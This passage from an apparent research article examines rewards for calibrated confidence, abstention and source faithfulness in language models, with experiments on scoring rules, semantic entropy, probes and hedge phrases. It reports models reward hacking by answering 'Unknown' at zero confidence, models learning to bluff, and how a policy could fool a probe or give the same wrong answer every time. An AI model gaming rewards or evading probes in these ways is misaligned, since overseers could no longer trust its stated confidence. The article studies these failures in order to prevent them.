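With a weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, models trained on the exploitable rewards sometimes replied only "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

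A design that uses a proper scoring rule is safe when a right answer given with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. A weight of 1 passes this test because both answers earn 0, but a weight of 2 fails because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score also resisted hacking at a reduced weight of about 0.19.

An exploitable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. On the BigMath maths problems, the model trained with weight 2 was almost as accurate as the one trained only for right answers, but on DeepMath its accuracy fell to nearly zero. A provably safe reward can also train a model poorly. A model trained with one such reward scored only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only for right answers. These experiments used models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and questions with a single checkable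 answer, so they are weak evidence about long answers.

### Agreement among samples

Developers can also estimate confidence without asking the model for a number. The two-answer check above is the simplest way. Semantic entropy, a measure associated with Farquhar and colleagues, uses more samples and groups together the answers that mean the same thing. If $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

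$$-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Suppose a model gives the footbridge's construction date as 1887 in six samples, 1891 in three and 1902 in one. The entropy is 0.90. If all ten samples give 1887, even in different words, the entropy is 0.

A high value suggests confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this as answering without enough knowledge, so that the answers vary arbitrarily between samples. Checking whether samples agree can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the example of common human misconceptions, which models can reproduce. In the SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 was still wrong on 20% of questions after the check.

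### Probes, and what training does to these signals

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as supported and unsupported claims. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traces the choice between answering and abstaining to a mechanism inside the model, which a probe might detect. A probe needs only one answer, so it takes far less compute than repeated sampling.

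Either signal can become unreliable when used as the reward. A policy rewarded only for agreement could earn the maximum by giving the same wrong date every time. A policy rewarded by a probe could make fewer unsupported claims, or it could learn to write them in ways the probe misses. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, training also changes those activations, while the probe still relies on the old patterns. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model avoids this mismatch, but the policy could still find wording that the probe misses, as it could with any judge.

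Training for other goals can weaken a model's confidence signals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options matched its accuracy well, but they matched it less well afterwards. Wei and colleagues found that majority voting over more samples steadily reduced Llama's errors before they trained it, but models trained only for accuracy lost much of this benefit.

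The confidence signal was not itself the reward in either case, so these results don't show how quickly a probe or an agreement score would fail if it were. The same goes for *Honesty Is a Race*, where the models that had learned to bluff still had the relevant information in their activations. A developer who does use such a reward can monitor it by having people, or a checker not used in training, label new outputs throughout the run.

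### Do hedges mean anything?

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether phrases such as "I think" reflect a model's confidence. They asked 13 models to answer questions from 11 datasets and to hedge when uncertain. They measured the model's confidence in each sentence as the share of further samples that did not contradict it, and averaged this over all the sentences containing a given phrase. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still do well, as long as its confidence was about the same each time it used the word.

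On new questions from the same dataset, a phrase's average confidence differed from the measured confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. "Possibly" may therefore signal different levels of confidence in answers about history and science.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but this was partly because the ranking included plain statements with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 with plain statements and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a model hedges seems to be more informative than which phrase it uses. Because preference judges tend to favour plain statements, training models on their preferences could remove even this rough signal.

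### Sure of the fact, but not of the source

Any of these confidence measures can miss unfaithfulness. If a model learned in training that the footbridge dates from 1887, it may give that date in every sample and accurately report 95% confidence, even though the article doesn't mention the date. Sampling more summaries might not help. If eight out of ten omit the date, none of them contradicts it, so Liu and Cohan's measure would give the date full confidence.

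The three-way reward has the same limitation. It gives +1 for a right answer even if the model ignored the retrieved text and answered from memory. To encourage faithfulness, the reward has to depend on whether the source contains the answer.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on each question twice, once with text that contains the answer and once with the key information missing, and instructs them to use only the text provided. Of 39 models, 35 were more prone to answer unsupported questions than to abstain on supported ones. Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0% of the unsupported questions and abstained on 7.5% of the supported ones. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the text didn't contain it, and within most model families the larger models did so more often.

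The researchers then used GRPO to train smaller models. When the text lacked the answer, abstaining earned +1 and any answer earned −1, even if it was true. When the text contained the answer, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining −1. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source text | Answered without support | Abstained despite support | Right when supported |
|---|---|---|---|
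| Several passages needed | 56.6% → 18.1% | 6.5% → 10.6% | 73.8% → 76.4% |
| One passage needed | 45.4% → 13.7% | 6.0% → 7.7% | 73.4% → 86.2% |
| Text that contradicts known facts | 47.0% → 12.3% | 18.5% → 19.2% | 29.6% → 47.0% |

The model also improved at following text that contradicts known facts, though its training included no such text. After training, it still followed such text less than half the time.

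The result depended on training with both supported and unsupported versions of the same questions. In another run, all supported questions needed several passages and all unsupported ones needed only one. The model apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking for support. It abstained on 61.7% of supported single-passage questions and answered 63.4% of unsupported questions that needed several passages.

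This method could suit dialogue, where a user may ask something the source doesn't cover. When the reader asks whether anyone has inspected the Station Road footbridge, the right reply is that the article doesn't say. In a summary, nobody has asked for the construction date, so abstaining means leaving it out. Rewarding abstention there would require identifying which details the model had chosen to omit.

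A confidence reward is easier to adapt. The model could state the probability that the source supports each sentence it writes, and a Brier reward could score those probabilities against an entailment checker's verdicts. Tan, Lin and colleagues warn that grading mistakes can distort the confidence a model learns to state. If the checker accepts invented dates 80% of the time, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 80% confidence in them.
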